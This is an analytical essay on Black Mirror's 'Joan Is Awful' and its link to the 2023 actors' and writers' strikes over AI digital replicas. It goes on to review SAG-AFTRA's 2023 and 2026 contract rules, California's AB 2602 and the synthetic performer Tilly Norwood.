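# Black Mirror's "Joan Is Awful" (2023), generative AI and rights over one's digital likeness

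## The episode and how it was made, 2022 to June 2023

"Joan Is Awful" is the first episode of the sixth series of *Black Mirror*, the British anthology drama that Charlie Brooker created in 2011. Brooker wrote it, Ally Pankiw directed it, and Netflix released it on 15 June 2023. It lasts a little under an hour and is much closer to farce than most of the series. Joan, a manager at a technology company, sits down to watch television one evening and finds a lavish drama about the day she has just had, with Salma Hayek playing her. Joan cannot stop the show because she gave her permission when she joined the streaming service. Hayek cannot stop it either, because she sold the service the right to generate her performance by computer using her image.

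People still cite the episode partly because it puts a film star's contract and an ordinary customer's contract into the same story, and partly because of when it came out. Hollywood's screenwriters had been on strike for six weeks and its actors joined them a month later, both partly over artificial intelligence. In WPR's *Charlie Brooker on the universe of ‘Black Mirror’*, Brooker said that people were striking "over almost precisely this". Harrison Richlin of the film site IndieWire, quoted by NAB Amplify, called the episode a "touchstone" for artists worried about the industry's investment in AI.

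A person's *likeness* is their recognisable face, body or voice. The *right of publicity*, which exists mainly in US state law, lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. *Generative AI* is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns it has learned from existing material. A *digital replica* is a computer-made copy of a real performer's likeness, which a producer uses to show the performer doing something they did not perform. SAG-AFTRA is the US union of screen actors and other performers, and the Writers Guild of America (WGA) is the screenwriters' union. Both unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming companies.

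### How Streamberry turns a life into a series

The fictional streaming service, Streamberry, is a parody of Netflix down to the sound that opens its programmes. Brooker told the magazine *Empire* that Netflix agreed "weirdly quickly" when he asked to copy its look, Bleeding Cool reported.

Streamberry bases its drama on Joan's day. She fires an employee on the board's orders, tells her therapist that her fiancé bores her a little, then meets an old boyfriend and ends up kissing him. Her phone and other devices pick up all of this. According to Marie Claire's *The 'Joan Is Awful' Ending From 'Black Mirror,' Explained*, Joan's lawyer compares this surveillance to the advertisements that appear after someone has mentioned a product aloud. A quantum computer, the "Quamputer", turns the data into a finished and edited drama by the same evening. The episode does not explain how. In Netflix's plot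 guide, the fullest explanation from Streamberry's chief executive, Mona Javadi, is "It's basically magic."

In the resulting series, a generated Hayek plays Joan, and other famous faces play the people around her. The events are roughly accurate, but the series makes Joan look worse by having her be openly cruel to the employee and start the kiss herself. Streamberry has about 800 million subscribers. Joan's fiancé watches the programme with her and leaves. Her employer fires her because the series has revealed company information she had promised to keep confidential. Streamberry can then dramatise the break-up too. Because the damage the series does to Joan's life provides new plot, it never runs out of story and needs no writer to invent one.

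Caemeron Crain, in TV Obsessive's *Black Mirror* (2023), complains that Joan never considers throwing her phone in the river to escape surveillance, though he concedes that other people's phones might monitor her just as well.

Joan and Hayek overhear Javadi explaining Joan's series to a journalist. The series is a test, as Streamberry intends to make one for every subscriber. It started with Joan because she is a "totally average, nobody person", and if the format works with her, it presumably works with anyone. The company also tried flattering versions, but viewers did not respond to them in the same way. The unflattering ones held people in a sort of horrified trance, which is good for engagement, so the title says "Awful" and not "Awesome".

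The planned product is therefore quite different from the series that ruins Joan, which has a mass audience. Brooker told Chen (2023), in *Charlie Brooker on Black Mirror and the ‘powerful advantages’ of AI*, that the subject was "hyper-targeted material" that a machine makes on the fly, mainly for one person to consume. Crain assumes that the subscriber's acquaintances would see it too, and he finds it little comfort that strangers would not. Marie Claire noticed a prop that fits Javadi's speech, a floor plan of Streamberry's research department that includes an "AI Prompt Writers Room".

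### Two contracts

Joan's contract is Streamberry's standard terms of service, which she accepted without reading. When she asks about suing, her lawyer tells her that by accepting the terms she "assigned [Streamberry] the right to exploit" her image and her whole life. In return, she got access to the service, as every subscriber does.

Hayek has licensed her digital likeness to Streamberry. Joan learns this when she proposes suing Hayek instead and her lawyer tells her that the actress is not actually performing. The lawyer explains that Streamberry may make the generated Hayek do whatever the company likes, and gives an obscene example involving an orangutan, but adds that the real Hayek would probably object to something like that. Acting on this remark, Joan dresses as a cheerleader, takes a large dose of laxatives and defecates in the aisle of a church during a stranger's wedding, so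 that Streamberry will show Hayek doing the same.

It partly works. Hayek is furious and goes to her own lawyer, who finds that the licence covers this too and specifically lists defecation in the fine print.

Joan's contract lets the company use her name, words and conduct, and it never needs to show her face. Under Hayek's contract, the company can use her face, body and voice to portray somebody else's conduct. Neither woman has a say over any particular scene, because each gave a general permission in advance that covers everything that follows.

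Hayek's part of the story had a precedent in Ari Folman's film *The Congress* (2013). Robin Wright plays a version of herself who lets a studio scan her and use the copy in its films, and who promises in exchange to give up acting. Brooker added the customer, Joan, who has no acting career and doesn't realize she has signed away any rights.

Pankiw has said the lesson for audiences is to read the terms and conditions before signing. Crain thinks the episode's criticism is weak here, because it still implies that a careful reader could protect herself by declining. He says *South Park* had ridiculed that idea twelve years earlier in "HumancentiPad". His complaint applies more to Joan than to Hayek, whose lawyer could have read her the licence before she signed it. Joan could only accept the terms as they stood or go without the service.

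### The levels, and the people in them

For most of the hour, the audience takes the Joan with Annie Murphy's face for the real one. When she and Hayek break into the computer room, a technician with Michael Cera's face tells them that Murphy's Joan is also a character in the series, on what he calls Fictive Level One. The woman whose life supplies the data is Source Joan, played by Kayla Lorette, whom the audience has not yet met.

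| Level | Joan at that level | Whom she sees in the role of Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Source Joan, a real woman | Annie Murphy |
| Fictive Level One | Joan with Annie Murphy's face | Salma Hayek |
| Fictive Level Two | Joan with Salma Hayek's face | Cate Blanchett |
| The next level | Joan with Cate Blanchett's face | Unknown |

Source Joan's day includes watching a programme about her day, so the programme must include a Joan who does the same, and so on upwards. Crain points out that an endless series would need an endless supply of licensed stars, and he would have preferred a loop in which Blanchett's Joan watches Murphy's.

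Clues before the reveal include a supposedly average woman's implausibly handsome house and a title card for the series at the very start. Lorette explains to Bitran (2023), in *Who Is Source Joan in 'Black Mirror' Season 6?*, that the crew shot Source Joan's world with natural light and the least cinematic camerawork of the episode's worlds because it was supposed to feel closest to the viewer's own.

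Hayek licensed her image for two parts, Joan on Level Two and herself on Level One. So the Hayek who rages at her lawyer about the licence is a digital replica that Streamberry is using under that same licence, and the Hayek who signed it never appears. The quarrel presumably dramatises one that Annie Murphy had with a lawyer in the real world, since Murphy turns up at Source Joan's side in the end.

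Joan is about to destroy the computer with an axe. Javadi begs her to stop, because destroying it will wipe out "billions of simulated souls who consider themselves to be real". The simulated Hayek, who has just learned that she is one of them, wants to live and also asks Joan to stop. Joan reasons that the series only replays what has already happened, so if she is standing there with an axe, Source Joan must already have used hers. She swings, Level One disappears, and the scene continues in reality, with Source Joan holding the axe and the real Annie Murphy next to her. The episode does not mention the simulated souls again. Source Joan and Murphy end up as friends under house arrest, with matching ankle monitors, and Source Joan runs a coffee shop, which she had always wanted to do.

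Crain says that Javadi's plea "doesn't land for Joan, and it shouldn't land for us." He contrasts Joan's copies with those in "USS Callister", an earlier *Black Mirror* episode in which a programmer traps digital copies of his colleagues inside a game. The viewer treats the colleagues' copies as people because they scheme and rebel on their own account, while Joan's copies have no choice in what they do.

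That is too hasty. The series is not a faithful replay, because Hayek's Joan behaves worse than Murphy's, so the copies do things their originals never did. Hayek's replica also fears for her life, which can hardly repeat anything in the real computer room, where smashing the machine put neither woman's existence at risk. And a creature that could not have acted otherwise might still suffer. A better reason to doubt that the copies have feelings is that a machine built to write gripping drama would give its characters speeches about wanting to live whether or not they felt anything. Brooker spends little time on the question and supplies nothing that would settle it.

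### Writing and filming

Brooker had wanted for some time to write about deepfakes, realistic fabricated images or video of real people. He had an idea about a news network that put out deepfakes and called them drama, but he could not find the story in it. Then he and his wife watched *The Dropout* (2022), in which Amanda Seyfried plays Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. The events were so recent that he joked that Holmes would soon go home, turn on the television and find *The Dropout* starting. In Netflix Tudum's *How ‘Black Mirror’ Made an ‘Existential Nightmare’* (2023), he says that in Holmes's place he would be most disturbed by the scenes of her goofing around and dancing to music, because he would wonder how the writers knew. This thought seems to have led to the surveillance plot.

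Brooker drafted the script in the summer of 2022. Tudum, Netflix's publicity site, visited the set that September, when Murphy was filming the scene with the ex-boyfriend in a Notting Hill restaurant. Hayek had come early to watch because she would play her version of the scene after lunch. Brooker later told the PA news agency, in an interview published by The Press and Journal, that "we wrapped it last October, something like that", so the work may have continued for a few weeks after the visit. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to wide public attention, on 30 November 2022. Brooker told Chen that the whole series had finished shooting by then.

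These dates show that Brooker was not chasing the headlines about ChatGPT, but the idea did have precedents. ChatGPT wrote text at its launch, whereas Streamberry's computer makes videos of famous people, and crude versions of those already existed. Inquirer Entertainment's *New ‘Black Mirror’ season begins by tackling actors’ anxiety about AI* (2023) mentions online deepfakes of Tom Cruise, Keanu Reeves and Hayek herself. ChatGPT changed the audience, which by June 2023 had spent half a year arguing about AI and creative work.

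Human actors played the episode's digital replicas. By Brooker's count there were some 42 speaking parts, because so many characters needed a second actor for the next level of the story. Murphy and Hayek wore wigs with Joan's blonde streak, while Lorette dyed her own hair. Pankiw had the three read scenes together so they could pick up one another's small gestures.

Brooker has given interviewers slightly different accounts of what he meant by the episode. In the fullest, given to the *Hollywood Reporter* and summarised by NAB Amplify, he says it "started out as a terms and conditions gag" about the rights people give up when they press "Accept", such as rights over the voice recordings that Amazon's Alexa devices upload, and that he was not trying to comment on actors. Elsewhere he starts from deepfakes and *The Dropout*. These accounts are largely compatible, since deepfakes were the subject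 he wanted, *The Dropout* gave him the situation, and the terms and conditions explain why Joan cannot sue. His claim that he was not trying to comment on actors is harder to reconcile with the finished script, in which an actress has a contract, a lawyer and a grievance of her own. He says in the same *Hollywood Reporter* interview that Murphy and Hayek were already thinking about fake images, especially of actresses.

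For Pankiw the episode is "ultimately about consent", and about how the media and society consume women. She describes the horror women feel when other people take control of their image. Jessica Rhoades, an executive producer, likewise saw in Joan how hard it is to be a woman whom others constantly judge, and never quite as she intended. Their reading explains the harm to Joan, which a joke about small print does not. The damage comes from Streamberry's slanted portrayal of her, and from everyone she knows believing it, much more than from its copying of her day.

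Murphy told reporters in June 2023 that people had used Hayek's image in "so many terrible and disrespectful ways", and that the two of them had talked about it during filming. Hayek's own remarks are mostly about the fun of making the episode. She told PA, in Westmeath Independent's *Salma Hayek says she is ‘very done with technology’*, that she was playing the versions of herself that other people imagine. One moment in the script made her hesitate, and The Independent quotes her asking herself, "Do I really want to do this? Am I going to get in trouble?" Hayek had read the script before she decided, while Murphy had agreed to the job without seeing it.

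## Reviews, and the actors' and writers' strikes of 2023

The WGA went on strike on 2 May 2023. "Joan Is Awful" came out on 15 June, in the strike's seventh week, and by then the actors were close to joining it. By 5 June, nearly 98 per cent of the SAG-AFTRA members who voted had authorised a strike, according to the union's summer magazine. Talks with the AMPTP ran until 12 July, and the union's board called the strike the next day. The two unions were on strike together for the first time since 1960. The writers settled in late September. The actors stayed out until 9 November, 118 days in all, according to *The Settled Actors’ Strike Brings Hollywood Back Online* (Schwartz, 2023).

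Most reviews appeared within a few days of the release, so critics had ChatGPT and the writers' strike in mind. The dispute over scanning actors, which turned the episode into a slogan, came four weeks later.

### What the critics made of it

Many reviewers remarked on the timing. Melanie McFarland of Salon (2023) called the episode "an almost supernaturally precise parable". She attributed such precision to "happenstance and informed guesswork": a science-fiction writer starts from something that exists and works out how it could go wrong. That fits Brooker's account, since deepfakes and unread contracts already existed when he wrote the script.

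Critics disagreed about how good "Joan Is Awful" was. Emily Bootle of the *i* newspaper thought it one of the most openly funny episodes of *Black Mirror*, and Alan Sepinwall of *Rolling Stone* considered the church scene a highlight. Ed Power of *The Daily Telegraph* found it much less funny than it seemed meant to be. *Rolling Stone* and Salon ranked it the best of the five new episodes, while the *Telegraph* and The A.V. Club ranked it the worst. Its 94 per cent approval on Rotten Tomatoes, from 17 reviews, does not show this disagreement, because the site counts only whether a review is favourable.

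Most critics admired Annie Murphy and Salma Hayek, but Ben Rosenstock of Vulture argued that Hayek draws attention away from Joan and hurts the story. That may be right as a judgement of the drama, but striking actors took up Hayek's half of the plot, with the licence and the lawyer.

Alex Cranz of The Verge doubted the logic of the simulated worlds and wondered why anyone would want to watch an "Is Awful" series. The second doubt is more serious, because the only evidence for the format's appeal is what Streamberry's chief executive tells a journalist. Brooker had been thinking about ordinary people whom the internet vilifies for a day, and they do draw crowds, so a mass audience for Joan's disgrace is believable. It is harder to see why a subscriber would keep paying for a nightly programme about how awful she herself is.

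Leila Jordan of *Paste* enjoyed the satire of Netflix but found the episode neither surprising nor introspective enough. Her complaint is related to the praise for the episode's timing, since a story that matches the news so closely has less to reveal.

Chris Taylor of Mashable objected to the satire itself, arguing that mockery can help its target get away with "pretty awful things" once the target "learns to play along". His examples were the toymaker Mattel, which let the film *Barbie* (2023) cast it as a villain, and Boris Johnson, who became popular partly by being the butt of jokes on the British panel show *Have I Got News for You*. Netflix played along by briefly renaming some of its social media accounts Streamberry and putting up a mock Streamberry website. Streaming Media similarly noted that commissioning the episode had made Netflix look "oddly strike-sympatico", even though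 actors and writers had the same grievances against it as against any other studio and it stood to gain from making television without them.

The episode probably did make Netflix look like a good sport. But Taylor's argument depends on the joke having taken some pressure off the company, and the strike is poor evidence for that, because the union's members used the episode against the studios, including Netflix.

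The episode won the Critics' Choice Super Award for best science fiction or fantasy series, limited series or television film, and Murphy won best actress in the same category.

### The dispute over scanning extras

On 13 July, as the talks collapsed, AMPTP's *Statement From the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding SAG-AFTRA* (2023) said the studios had offered "a groundbreaking AI proposal that protects actors' digital likenesses". At the union's press conference that day, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that under the proposal studios could scan background actors for one day's pay, own the scans and use them in any production "for the rest of eternity", without further consent or pay. Gizmodo's *Hollywood’s ‘Groundbreaking’ AI Proposal for Actors Sounds Like a Nightmare* raised the possibility that a studio could scan an unknown actor, wait for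 her to become famous and then use the old scan to star her in a film.

The studios denied the union's claim. According to AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023), their offer let a company use an extra's digital replica only in the film for which the extra was hired. Any other use would require the extra's consent and separate bargaining, with a minimum payment. The denial has the same date as the press conference but reached readers more slowly. Next TV received it on the Friday morning and added it to *Hollywood Actors Strike, Say Producers Proposed Tangible Today, Super-Scary, Here-and-Now Plan*, a story that led with the union's version.

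Four days later, SAG-AFTRA put its case in writing in *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023). The letter changed the one day's pay to "a half a day's labor", after which it said the studios could use the likeness "for any purpose forever without their consent". The union also accused the studios of wanting to write new scenes for principal actors without informed consent, and to train AI systems on performances without consent or payment. The letter is written as a dialogue between "Us" and "Them", but the union wrote both parts, including a studio reply that reads only "No."

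A chart attached to the letter sets each union proposal beside the studios' answer as of 13 July. Some entries are very exact, such as a flat $35 for extras who do their own hair and make-up. The entry on AI is vaguer, recording only that the studios "failed to address many vital concerns" and so left performers at risk of losing most of their work to digital replicas. It does not mention the scan, the fee or the use for eternity, which is odd because the union's leaders had just made them the most famous grievance of the strike.

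Neither side's statements quote the clause, so nobody can settle the matter from them. Both sides assumed that studios would make replicas of extras. The AMPTP never said what an extra would earn for the scan, so neither a full day's pay nor a half day's pay is confirmed. The two sides directly contradict each other on reuse in other films, but the studios' July statement does not specify when the extra would have to consent.

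That gap matters because SAG-AFTRA told its members in October that the companies were still demanding "consent" on the first day of employment for the use of a replica across "an entire cinematic universe". The union put "consent" in quotation marks because an extra who refuses to sign on the first morning may well lose the job. If the July offer worked like this, the two accounts are closer than they look, because the studio would have had a signature that the extra had little choice about giving.

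Even so, Crabtree-Ireland's claim that reuse would come with no compensation conflicts with the minimum payment the studios had specified. The AMPTP went further in a later, undated statement. It said that a performer must consent specifically to each new use of a replica and be paid for it, and that it had "explicitly confirmed" to the union that this covered extras. It added that existing rules on how many union extras a production must hire each day would stay in force. The confirmation suggests that the union had found the earlier wording unclear on whether extras were covered.

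Schwartz adds that studios and networks had previously asked extras to sign over their likenesses for use in show after show, though he names no production. On this evidence, Crabtree-Ireland probably overstated the offer, but he had reason to worry about how companies would use loose wording.

According to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), the union recognised that members could earn money by licensing their images. It did not try to ban replicas, but wanted members to give informed consent for each project, with separate bargaining for every additional use.

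### The "zombie clause"

By November the argument had moved from extras to well-paid actors. On Saturday 4 November the AMPTP submitted what it called its "last, best and final" offer. The union replied on Monday 6 November that several essential items were still open, but named only AI.

The disputed clause covered "Schedule F" performers, a category in the union's contract for actors who earn more than $32,000 for a television episode or $60,000 for a film, according to Common Dreams' *'A Nightmare Scenario'* (2023). The studios would pay to scan these actors. The union also wanted payment whenever a studio reused a scan, and consent from the actor's estate if the actor had died. According to TVLine's *Proposed No-Consent Use Of Dead, Scanned Actors Holds Up SAG-AFTRA Talks*, citing *The Hollywood Reporter*, the clause let studios use scans of dead performers without asking the estate or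 the union. Engadget quotes a union-side source from the same *Hollywood Reporter* story, who called it a "loophole to exploit performers".

The studios' side again described milder terms. Confino (2023), in *Hollywood is fighting over the ‘Zombie Clause’*, quotes an unnamed source on that side who said that the fee for a scan would reflect the work the actor would otherwise have done, and that producers would need new consent for any other project, including sequels. If the actor had died, consent would have to come from the estate, the actor's representatives or whoever "owns their rights as determined by law".

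Those last words may explain part of the disagreement. A producer who promises to ask whoever owns the rights might have nobody to ask where the law gives nobody such a right after death. A guarantee in the union's contract would not depend on that law. This is a guess, since both sides described the clause only through anonymous sources, but it would explain why each believed its own version.

The television writer David Slack called it the "zombie" clause and compared the result to an episode of *Black Mirror*. He expected actors to be "scanned once, given one check, and then sent home forever". He thought this would also hurt agents and managers, who live on a share of actors' fees, and publicists and event managers, who need living stars for premieres. Slack was describing what the studios might eventually do with such a power, which goes well beyond what their source admitted to wanting.

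The union approved a tentative deal on 8 November that required "clear and conspicuous" consent for replicas, the Los Angeles Times reported in *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023).

### The episode on the picket line

The comparisons with "Joan Is Awful" began almost as soon as Crabtree-Ireland had finished speaking. Alban collected them from social media for the Daily Dot in *‘This is literally the plot of a Black Mirror episode’*. An unnamed SAG-AFTRA member told the trade paper Deadline that actors saw the episode as "a documentary of the future", in which producers sell their likenesses and use them however they want. This was only one member of a union of 160,000, but the idea had clearly spread. Someone joined a picket line dressed as Joan in her cheerleader outfit. Brooker saw a photograph of it, according to The Express Tribune's *Black Mirror creator Charlie Brooker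 on the spooky timeliness* (2024). Ally Pankiw, the director, had already declared her support for the writers when she introduced the episode at a screening.

The episode was still being cited after the strikes. An essay excerpted in RealClearBooks' *What Hollywood Is Missing About A.I* (2025) recalls it as the strikers' worst case of "studio indifference to ethics and quality". The episode fits the charge about ethics but not the one about quality. Streamberry's series is lavish and gripping and its audience loves it, which is a worse prospect for actors and writers than a machine that makes bad television.

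CinemaBlend warned at the time that the studios' offer was not an "apples-to-apples" match for what happens to Hayek in the episode. But Hayek does give general permission in advance, and SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of wanting the same from extras.

The people signing are quite different, though. Hayek is a star with a lawyer, and Streamberry wants her because audiences know her face, while a studio wants an extra's unknown face to fill a crowd. As with Hayek, the company wants the extra's face and body, but the extra has roughly Joan's bargaining power, since she can only sign the form or go home. The November clause is a closer match for Hayek because it dealt with well-paid actors and the reuse of their scans, but it came four months after the slogan.

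SAG-AFTRA could stop production to protect its members, but neither it nor the WGA bargained for subscribers like Joan. A complete victory for both unions would not have changed her position. Most of the strikers' comparisons to the episode left out her half of the story, even though it gives the episode its title.

Murphy drew a much broader lesson. She told TheWrap in the seventh week of the writers' strike that "some of the most brilliant minds in the world are calling for a pause" in AI, and that she hoped people would listen. She was presumably thinking of the open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop, but even a pause would have done little for an extra, because a studio could scan her and reuse her image with the technology it already had.

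The writers feared that studios would generate scripts by computer and hire people only to tidy them up. The WGA demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material. Under the contract its members ratified in October 2023, AI output cannot count as a writer's work or reduce a writer's credit. The contract also bars companies from making writers use AI, though a writer may choose to if the company agrees.

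Brooker knew that fear himself. In a later *Hollywood Reporter* interview, summarised by NAB Amplify, he describes the "raw animal panic" a writer feels on first seeing what generative AI can produce. He called the episode "super timely" in June 2023, and a year later called the timing "spooky" and "surreal". He also remembered "slightly wiping my brow with relief that we got the episode out before" the argument about AI and the strikes took off, and said he hoped the episode had "added to the conversation". He did not say why he was relieved, but a few months later the same script would have looked like a comment on the strike, and viewers would have struggled to believe it began as a joke about terms and conditions.

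## What actors' contracts require before a digital copy is used, 2023 to 2026

The contract that ended the actors' strike in November 2023, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), has about sixteen pages on digital copies and AI-generated performers. It sets separate rules for extras and principal actors, and defines two kinds of replica for the latter. A producer makes an *employment-based digital replica* in connection with an actor's job on a production and with her physical participation, typically a scan. An *independently created digital replica* is a recognisable copy of an actor, used to play a character in a production that has not hired her for the role. The actor may own this copy and license it out.

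### The 2023 rules

A company that wants to scan an actor must tell her at least 48 hours beforehand, or when it hires her if that is less than 48 hours before the scan, and get her consent. It needs consent again before it uses the replica to generate anything new. Both consents must be "clear and conspicuous". *A.I. Consent* (2024), a SAG-AFTRA bulletin for members, explains that bold type is not enough and that the actor must be able to sign or initial the consent separately.

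Consent to a use is valid only if the company has given a "reasonably specific description" of it. The company doesn't need consent if the result stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", or if the change is one of many routine post-production jobs. For example, it may adjust an actor's pitch, tidy a costume or change dialogue about a plane crash for the version it sells to airlines.

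To use an actor's digital replica in another production, the company must describe the new use, negotiate again and get a new signature, which it cannot collect when it first hires the actor. This rule addresses the union's complaint about consent for a whole "cinematic universe". An exception covers projects that the company names at the outset, such as a trilogy. The company must describe the use in each film and must employ the actor in each, unless the actor has died by then. Extras can never consent to use in other projects when they are hired.

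An actor scanned on a day with no other work normally earns a day's pay. If the replica then plays scenes she would have acted herself, the company estimates how many days she would have needed and pays her for that many, unless her existing fee would have covered the work. She also earns residuals, which are payments for repeats and sales to new markets.

An extra scanned on a separate day also gets a day's pay, the same figure as in the July 2023 dispute. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, that pay covers the replica's use as an extra in the same film. Studios may not use such replicas to avoid hiring the extras that the union's staffing rules require.

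The text also settled the argument over the "zombie clause". High earners under Schedule F get no guaranteed fee when a studio reuses their replicas, though the studio still needs their consent and they can bargain for more. The studios therefore conceded little on pay, but the union gained more on dead actors. If an actor gave no valid consent while alive, the company must seek consent from the representative who holds the actor's rights "as determined by applicable law", or from the union if it cannot find one. That phrase closely follows the studios' wording from November, but the union's role as a fallback should mean the company always has someone to ask.

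Disputes go to arbitration, and the arbitrator can award only money. An actor cannot use these rules to stop a film.

### California's AB 2602

A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so SAG-AFTRA also sponsored a California bill, AB 2602, which became law in September 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024) quotes the bill's author as saying that some entertainment contracts "grant full use of a performer's voice and likeness forever". The committee received no opposition to the bill.

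The law is narrower than a ban on vague clauses. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a replica clause in a contract for personal or professional services is unenforceable only if it meets three conditions together:

- It allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A clause without one can still stand if the uses fit the contract and the fundamental character of what the person recorded.
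- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a signed document, nor a union whose contract expressly covers replicas.

A vague clause therefore remains valid if a qualifying lawyer or union represented the performer. The statute most helps performers who sign without such representation. It adds little for members working under SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract, which already covers replicas. The statute applies to replica performances recorded from 1 January 2025, even under older contracts. It cancels only the offending clause, and only for those performances.

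### The 2026 contract

SAG-AFTRA reached its next deal with the studios without a strike. According to Screen Daily, 91.4 per cent of voters approved it, on a turnout of 19.3 per cent. The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The table compares its main terms on replicas with the earlier position. The new terms come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

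| Issue | From 2023 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from a film's own footage, without a scan | Unclear, since the definition required physical participation | Counts as employment-based, with all the same protections |
| Changes that keep to what was "scripted" | No rule on which script counts | Only a script the actor received by the last day she performed the scene |
| Pay for an independently created replica | Open to negotiation | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals where a human would earn them |
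| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from 1 July 2027 |
| Use during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented to that use | Barred where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Transfer of a replica to a new owner | No specific rule | The seller stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the rules in writing |

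The new definition of "scripted" closes a loophole that would have let a studio rewrite a scene after the actor had filmed it, alter her performance to match and argue that the result was still "as scripted".

Studios can now build a convincing replica from ordinary footage, and the rule on scans addresses this change. SAG-AFTRA had already told members in *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) that any replica a company first made for a film they worked on was employment-based, but the 2023 wording gave studios grounds to dispute the union's reading.

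The strike rule matters more to the union than to any one actor. Under the old terms, a studio that had collected actors' consents before a strike could have used their replicas to continue production during it.

The union got much less on the use of performances to train AI. If a studio licenses its films or programmes to an outside company for payment, to train a commercial generative AI system open to the public, it must notify the union and discuss the deal if asked. The rule gives actors no veto and no guaranteed share of the money.

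### Tilly Norwood

The replica rules all assume there is a real actor to ask for consent. Tilly Norwood, a young woman generated by the London studio Particle6, does not provably resemble any particular person. Her creator, Eline van der Velden, presented her at the Zurich Summit in September 2025 and hinted that an agency would soon sign her. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort* reported that the debut seemed "little more than a publicity stunt", but that actors were furious.

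SAG-AFTRA responded that Norwood was "not an actor" but a character from a computer program trained on the work of professional performers without permission or payment. Van der Velden, quoted by Fortune (2025), hoped people would welcome AI "as part of the wider artistic family". She later argued in CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* that Norwood was creating work for Hollywood's creative people. That may well be true of writers and designers, but it does not answer the actors, whose jobs a synthetic performer would take.

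The 2023 contract already covered such characters, which it called synthetic performers. A studio that wanted to put one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over it. It also needed an actor's consent if it had asked its software for that actor's eyes or nose by name and the feature was recognisable in the result. It did not need consent from actors whose performances were only among the software's training examples.

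In the 2026 talks, the union proposed a "Tilly tax", a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real one (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*). Crabtree-Ireland said, "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans."

The studios rejected the tax but agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. That value is judged against the alternatives, including what the studio could have done with a real actor's digital replica. If a studio breaks the rule, an arbitrator can award the union more than a human actor would have earned.

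The tax would have been easier to apply, because a producer would only have had to pay the fee. The new test is stricter in one way, since a rich studio cannot buy permission, but its central phrase is very open to interpretation. A producer will presumably argue that a face which never ages or falls ill adds value. Lower costs alone should not count, because they add nothing to the film, but the first arbitrator will have to settle such questions.

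Norwood's first feature might not be subject to the test. She will star in *Misaligned* as an AI being with "no real body" and "no childhood", according to *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026). The contract restricts synthetic performers in human roles, and a studio could argue that this role is not human.

### Hayek's licence under these rules

If Streamberry had signed the union's contract, and Salma Hayek had licensed it a digital copy of herself without taking a job on the series, the Joan with Hayek's face would be an independently created replica. The copy would qualify because it is recognisable, plays a character and appears in a production that did not hire Hayek for the part. Hayek would have to sign a clear and conspicuous consent, with a reasonably specific description of the use, before Streamberry released anything.

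Streamberry has Hayek's signature. Its fine print is hardly conspicuous, but larger type would fix that. The first requirement Streamberry cannot meet is a description of how the copy will be used. When Hayek signs, Joan has not yet lived the days that the series will dramatise, so nobody can tell Hayek what her copy will do in it.

Streamberry's lawyers would point out that the licence expressly mentions defecation and argue that a list of permitted acts is as specific as anyone can reasonably expect for a show made the same day. I doubt this would work, because a list long enough to cover whatever Joan might do is still a general permission. SAG-AFTRA also tells members that a studio seeking advance consent for a series must describe how it will use an employment-based replica in each episode, and an arbitrator might well apply the same standard here.

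If Streamberry had scanned Hayek for an earlier film and obtained the licence as part of that job, the replica would be employment-based. A company cannot obtain consent for other productions when it hires an actor, so the licence would be invalid from the day she signed it, however well it described the series. The exception for trilogies would not apply, because Streamberry does not employ her on the series.

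Streamberry's best defence also depends on the kind of replica. A studio needs no consent for an independently created replica if the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the use, and the contract lists satire and docudrama as possible examples. The contract has no such exception for an employment-based replica. Streamberry could argue correctly that its series is a docudrama, but the series is about Joan, and it does not need Hayek's face to tell Joan's story.

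Hayek also appears in the series as herself, and the contract may not protect her there. Its definition of an independently created replica covers a copy playing a character "and not as the natural performer himself/herself". Read literally, it excludes the scenes in which the generated Hayek shouts at her lawyer. She could argue that this Hayek is largely invented and therefore a character. If that argument failed, she would have to rely on the right of publicity.

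AB 2602 would probably not help Hayek, because she has a union whose contract covers replicas. If she won her arbitration, she would get money, but the series could continue. To comply with the contract, Streamberry would have to send her each day's script and wait for her signature. This would be quite practical, since the company can make an hour of television by the evening, and it would give Hayek the control over particular scenes that she lacks in the episode.

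### Refusing a scan, and work outside the contract

In its *FAQs on AI*, SAG-AFTRA tells members that a producer can refuse to hire them if they decline a scan. The union adds that producers already made scans a condition of employment but were "less open about it", and that actors now learn of the demand in advance. Satu Runa, a member quoted in Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations*, expected young or desperate actors to feel pressure "to just check the box".

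Runa is right about the first job, because notice does not help an actor much when the only alternative is to go without work. Since July 2026 a producer must have an "articulable business reason" for requesting a scan, but it does not have to volunteer the reason. Her objection is weaker for later productions. A studio can refuse to hire an actor who won't be scanned, but it cannot take the actor's consent for other productions at the time of hiring, outside a narrow exception for named projects.

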